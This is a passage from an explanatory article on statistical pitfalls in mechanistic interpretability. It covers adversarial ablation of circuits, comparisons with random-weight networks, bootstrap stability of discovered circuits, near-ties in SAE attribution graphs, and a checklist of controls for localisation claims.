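| 150 pieces, found with the adversary | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Some of the six pieces carry information from "princess" to the next word, and others respond to "lost" by making a pronoun more likely. They also work when "lady" replaces "princess". But they favour "her" more strongly than the whole model does, which is a reason to doubt that they are a complete explanation. According to Braun and colleagues, the six don't suppress the other pathways, which would predict different words.

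The bracket example shows that the ordinary test can also miss parts that the intact model needs. Removing the relevant output pieces of an early attention layer from the intact model cut the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. Braun and colleagues then removed the same pieces from a set of 158 that they had found with the adversary. The probability stayed close to 1 when everything outside the set was at zero, so the pieces looked dispensable, but it fell to 0.021 when the adversary controlled the rest.

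Braun and colleagues believe that the same problem affects much of the published work on finding subnetworks. For instance, the circuit of about 200 neurons for agreement passed a test that held the other MLP neurons at their means. This shows that the circuit passes with the other neurons at those values, but not that other values would be harmless.

How strong the adversary should be is an open question. Braun and colleagues' own decomposition of the model fails if the optimiser runs for long enough. The divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. They argue against demanding complete robustness, because an adversary can exploit random interference from parts that the model isn't using. They suggest requiring robustness to the ablations that researchers are likely to perform instead. That seems sensible, but it leaves the size of a circuit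 partly up to the researcher.

A larger circuit isn't necessarily a better account of where the ability is located, either. Some of the 150 pieces may only make rival words less likely, without helping to determine that "her" is right. Those pieces still matter to the output, so they raise the same doubt about premise 2.

### Which claims survive

A researcher can stop claiming that an ability is located only in a particular set of components and still claim that the set is necessary for the ability, sufficient for it or specific to it. The objections affect these claims differently.

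| Objection | Necessity | Sufficiency | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The component is a relay | Survives | Fails for the relay alone | Needs a separate test, since a relay may serve many tasks |
| The patch opens a dormant pathway | The patch doesn't test it | Survives only as the power to change the output | The patch doesn't test it |
| The ablation puts the model in an abnormal state | Doubtful unless other kinds of ablation agree | Doubtful if replacing the rest causes the abnormal state | Survives if the control tasks are unharmed |
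| Other components compensate | Survives if the drop is large, but a small drop is inconclusive | Survives | Doubtful, because compensation can hide harm to other abilities |
| Edits work equally well elsewhere | Editing doesn't test it | Survives only as the power to change the output | A selective edit doesn't establish it |
| Random pruning does as well after retraining | Survives for the model before retraining | Not tested for small sets | Often fails in the artificial networks, and untested in Llama |
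| An adversary can break the circuit | Survives for the parts found, but the list is incomplete | Survives only for the replacement values tested | Unaffected |

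## Telling a real localisation from chance

Attribution patching and factorisation always produce a result, even on a network with random weights. Any ranking of MLP neurons has a top 0.1%, and a factorisation with k set to 100 gives 100 factors. If the scores of Llama 3 8B's 458,752 neurons were only normally distributed noise, the top 0.1% would still be 459 neurons, all scoring more than three standard deviations above the average.

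High attribution scores can be accurate even in an untrained network. Replacing "keys" with "key" changes the network's activations, which affect its logits for "are" and "is". Activation patching would therefore confirm that the top neurons affect the metric, although the network can't do agreement. Factorisation would probably also find groups of neurons with recognisable meanings, because a word always enters the network as the same vector and tends to activate the same neurons. A factor for "resonate", like the one Shafran and colleagues found in Llama, might appear without any training.

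### Networks with random weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for how many it made. The paper reproduces the mistake in a BERT model with random weights, where some activations correlate "significantly" with whether a film review is positive.

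A correction for the number of comparisons removes that error. It doesn't help when an effect is much larger than chance but an untrained network produces it too. For this case, the paper proposes running the whole analysis on B randomised copies of the network and calculating

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real model) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies the smallest possible p is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099.

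The researchers tried this on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. Sentiment probes beat guessing in every layer of the trained BERT, but they did not significantly beat probes on 100 randomised copies in any layer. Part-of-speech probes significantly beat those on the randomised copies only in the middle layers. Much of the information is already in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

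One test on Pythia-160M kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the latitude and longitude of named places. This fell to about 38% after the random layers and rose slightly after the trained layers. Keeping the embeddings tests what the later layers add, which is the more relevant comparison for a claim about neurons in those layers.

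These experiments don't cover attribution scores or factorisation. The closest evidence the paper cites is from Heap and colleagues, who found that sparse autoencoders produce seemingly interpretable features in randomly initialised transformers.

Testing every neuron separately against randomised networks isn't feasible. A standard correction for 458,752 tests divides the 5% threshold by that number, and reaching a p-value that small would take about nine million networks. A single test of the whole list needs only 20. The researcher could ablate the listed neurons and use the fall in the metric on new minimal pairs as the test statistic.

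### New prompts, different circuits

A result can beat an untrained network and still depend heavily on the prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested this for EAP-IG. They used bootstrapping, drawing 100 new data sets from the original prompts with replacement, so that some prompts appeared more than once and others not at all, and found a circuit for each. They also tried new prompts of the same kind, and paraphrased prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap between pairs of circuits.

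| Model and task | Bootstrap | Fresh prompts | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 Small, agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, greater-than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, greater-than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
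| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Only GPT-2's agreement circuit meets this threshold, and it probably consists of a single edge.

The bootstrap figures may exaggerate the problem. Fresh prompts changed the circuit less than resampling the old ones did, although they also bring sampling noise and should change it at least as much. The circuits from fresh prompts were also far more faithful. On IOI in Llama 3.2 1B, they gave a different answer from the full model on 15% of prompts, compared with 66% for the bootstrap circuits. So the two experiments probably differed in more than the choice of prompts. Many of the Llama circuits were also tiny. With the default settings, the IOI circuit had seven edges, so replacing two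 of them would lower the overlap to 5/9, or 0.56.

Part of the variation comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues patched every edge of GPT-2 Small individually, the standard deviation of a typical edge's effect across prompts was about half the average effect. For the gradient estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. Averaging over many prompts makes this variation tolerable. If the standard deviation equals the average, the standard error over 300 independent pairs is about 6% of the average. An error of that size can reorder edges with similar scores but not push a dominant edge off the list.

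The method's settings also mattered. On the greater-than task in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, two versions of EAP-IG produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges, with only three in common. The circuits disagreed with the full model on 20% and 19% of prompts.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a tiny network to explain how different circuits can do equally well. Its input x is 0 or 1, units A and B both copy x, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. With everything outside the circuit set to zero, A alone, B alone and both together all reproduce the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves A and B tied, and more prompts can't break the tie. Interventions can distinguish the circuits, because if a researcher sets A to 1 while x is 0, the real network outputs 1 but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Only the circuit with both units correctly predicts the result of every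 such intervention. The paper recommends reporting all the candidate circuits until someone finds an intervention that separates them.

### Near-ties at the cut-off

Overlap can be low even when the method has found the same mechanism. Suppose resampling replaces 40 neurons in a list of 200. The Jaccard overlap is then 160/240, or 0.67. But if those 40 neurons each scored close to the cut-off of 0.01 and the list's scores add up to 10, they contributed only about 4% of the total. Méloux and colleagues found 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 Small, using many combinations of settings. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. The most common edge was in 92% of the circuits and the 50th most common in 49%. Reporting how often each component appears is therefore more informative than reporting a single overlap.

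Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied near-ties in SAEs that keep only a fixed number of top-scoring features at each token. An attribution graph uses gradients to predict how features in one layer affect those in the next, assuming that the next layer's SAE keeps the same features. In five pairs of public SAEs for small Pythia models, setting one feature to zero changed which features the next layer's SAE kept in 74 to 89% of cases. In one pair, the median error of the graph's predictions was 74% of the size of the true change. Choosing the top features again after adding the predicted changes cut the error to 12%.

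The corrected graph was worse than the ordinary graph at predicting the model's output. On subject-verb agreement, its average error in the logit difference was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the ordinary graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. The newly selected features accounted for only 8% of the intervention's effect on the output. A large change in the list of active features can therefore have little effect on the model's behaviour.

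Near-ties also explained much of the disagreement between training runs. Li trained SAEs from different random seeds and rewrote one run's graph using the other run's features. The rewrite recovered 85% of the graph with all of the other run's features, but only 47% with just the selected ones. Adding back the tenth of the unselected features nearest the cut-off made up 73% of that drop, while adding back a random tenth made up 11%.

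Another approach is to make the scores depend less on wording. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, rank attention heads and MLP weight matrices without any alternative prompts. They

1. write five paraphrases of each of 100 examples;
2. compute the gradient of the task loss with respect to the model's weights, and average it over the paraphrases of each example;
3. find the few directions that account for 95% of these averaged gradients, separately for the attention heads and the MLP matrices of each layer;
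4. score each head or matrix by its share of those directions, multiplied by how consistently the gradients point the same way across examples.

One test in GPT-2 Small compared the method's top 26 heads with the 26 in the hand-made IOI circuit. The method found 15 to 16 of the circuit's heads on average, whether it used 2 paraphrases or 15. With five paraphrases, it found exactly 16 from each of three random seeds. These counts don't show whether the method picked the same heads each time, because two lists that each contain 16 of the circuit's heads could have as few as six heads in common.

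### Matching factors between runs

Since the order and scale of the factors are arbitrary, comparing two runs of a factorisation takes four steps:

1. Calculate the cosine similarity between every factor in one run and every factor in the other.
2. Pair the factors one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Count the pairs above a threshold chosen in advance, such as 0.9.
4. Report the share of factors that recur, averaged over many pairs of runs.

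Suppose one run on four neurons gives factors A = (2, 1, 0, 0), B = (0, 0, 3, 1) and C = (1, 0, 0, 2). Another gives D = (0, 0, 6, 2), E = (4, 1, 0, 0) and F = (0, 2, 0, 1). These are their similarities:

| | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| B | 1.00 | 0 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

The best pairing is A with E, B with D, and C with F. C is slightly closer to E than to F, but E is a much better match for A. Two of the three pairs exceed 0.9, so 67% of the factors recur. A researcher could base a claim on A or B, but C may have appeared only because of the starting point.

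With semi-NMF, the similarity should keep its sign, because a value near −1 means that two factors push the same neurons in opposite directions and so don't match.

When two runs have different numbers of factors, the researcher should also check whether a few factors from one run add up to a factor from the other. For example, a run with four factors might split A into (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), whose similarities to A are 0.89 and 0.45. Neither passes the threshold, but together they add up to exactly A. For Li's SAEs, matching features one to one recovered 22% of another run's whole graph, while allowing combinations recovered 57%.

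The share that recurs also needs a baseline. Two random factors that each contain 143 of a layer's 14,336 neurons share 1.4 neurons on average, which gives a similarity of about 0.01 if the weights are equal. But a few very active neurons may appear in most factors and make them look alike. To measure this effect, the researcher can shuffle each neuron's activations among the inputs, factorise the shuffled table from two random starts and match the results. Shuffling preserves how active each neuron is but removes any pattern of neurons being active together.

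A factor that reappears from different random starts can still come from a coincidence in the sentences, because every run uses the same text. Factorising two separate halves of the text and comparing the factors tests for this. Similar quality scores, like those Shafran and colleagues got from random and k-means starts, don't show that two runs produced the same factors.

### What observed activations cannot predict

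A factor can recur in every run without affecting the output. Suppose three models each contain neurons a and b, which have equal activations on every prompt, but each model combines them differently.

| Formula for the metric | Metric on ordinary prompts | Change when b is set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| a | a | 0 |
| b | a | −a |
| 2a − b | a | +a |

The three models have identical activations and outputs on every ordinary prompt, so any correlation, probe or factorisation computed from these values must be the same for all three. Yet ablating b has no effect in one model, lowers the metric in another and raises it in the third.

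*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves a general version of this. If an intervention moves the activations along a direction in which they never vary across the observed prompts, the observations are compatible with an average effect of any size, positive or negative. The exception is when the researcher can rule out some of the possible models in advance.

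Observed activations can predict an intervention's effect under favourable conditions. If a and b varied separately and the metric were linear in both, ordinary regression would recover any of the three formulas. Guo and colleagues show that a linear probe's prediction can go wrong because the output responds nonlinearly, because other activations vary along with the one the probe reads, or because the size of the change varies with the model's sensitivity to it. Ablation is prone to the last problem because it changes a component most where the component is most active.

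Guo and colleagues compared probes with gradients on SAE features from GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. When ablating a single feature had some effect, gradients predicted the direction of that effect in 91 to 97% of cases and probes in only 17 to 35%. Probes can fall below 50% because a probe that reads only the last token predicts no change for a feature that is inactive there. In an example that they chose afterwards, Gemma 2 9B completes a sentence about the language of Turkey. Ablating the feature ranked first by an activation-based score barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it from 34.9% to 40.3%.

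This is a strong reason to factorise attribution scores, or at least to calculate an attribution score for each factor of the activations before interpreting it.

### Formal tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideals for a circuit into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit is about as likely to outscore the full model as the reverse, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points.
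- **Independence:** after the circuit is gone, the rest of the model's score on a prompt is unrelated to the full model's score.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit changes its score more than removing an edge from a random path added to it usually does.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuit was certain.

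| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence, small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation, small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 Small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests if the data show no significant departure from the ideal, so it passes more easily when there are too few prompts. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often these tests miss a real fault. Failures are more informative than passes. About half the edges in the greater-than circuit and a fifth of those in the IOI circuit could be removed without much loss of faithfulness.

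Two easier tests compare a circuit with 100 random ones. To pass at the 5% level, the circuit has to beat at least 96 of them, which shows that it would beat more than 90% of all such circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so they are far from arbitrary, even though they fail all three strict tests.

When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with ones from alternative prompts, removing the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than replacing every edge in the model. This didn't happen when they used zeros instead. One possible reason is that components that work against the right answer keep running when only the circuit is removed. Whatever the reason, the size of the drop in performance is a poor measure of a circuit's quality by itself.

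*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* later extended these tests by replacing random circuits with randomised networks and applying the same kind of test to other methods, such as probes. Méloux and colleagues point out that Shi and colleagues test one fixed circuit, so passing their tests doesn't show that new prompts would lead to the same circuit.

### Six checks for a claim

A researcher who claims that 200 MLP neurons carry out subject-verb agreement should be able to report the following checks.

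| Check | False conclusion it rules out |
|---|---|
| Actually patch the top neurons | The neurons affect the verb, when the gradient estimate was simply wrong |
| Ablate random sets matched for layer and activation size | These neurons are special, when others like them would do as much damage |
| Repeat the analysis on an untrained or incapable model | The method has found an ability, when it gives similar results without one |
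| Test on new prompts with another template | The neurons handle agreement, when they handle one sentence pattern |
| Use a second kind of ablation | The model needs the neurons, when the replacement values caused the damage |
| Measure unrelated abilities | The neurons are specific to agreement, when removing them harms the model in general |

The researcher builds 100 matched random sets, each time replacing every neuron on the list with another from the same layer that has a similar average absolute activation. Matching only the number of neurons would make the test too easy to pass, because late layers act on the logits more directly and removing a very active neuron changes the residual stream more. If none of the 100 sets does as much damage as the list, p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

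Even a comparison with random components matched by size can expose a false localisation. In Pythia-160M, Zhang and colleagues labelled nine attention heads "universal". Restricting the residual stream to the directions associated with these heads raised the metric on a gender-bias task by 0.96, but using random components raised it at least as much.

A trained model that lacks the ability being studied is a useful control alongside an untrained one because it has learned ordinary English. Han and colleagues used GPT-2 Small in this way. The control model should receive the same prompts as the large model and go through every step of the analysis, including the selection of its own top neurons. Testing the large model's neuron list on it would be meaningless, since neuron 500 in one model does not correspond to neuron 500 in another.

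The new template should change the sentence structure as well as the nouns. Yao and colleagues' 19 components fail on sentences with an added adverb, and a test that only put new nouns in the old template would not have revealed this.

The researcher also has to choose the length of the list before looking at the test prompts. Trying ten lengths and reporting the best one makes a good result more likely to occur by chance. If the length has to be chosen from data, the researcher should use a separate set of prompts to choose it.
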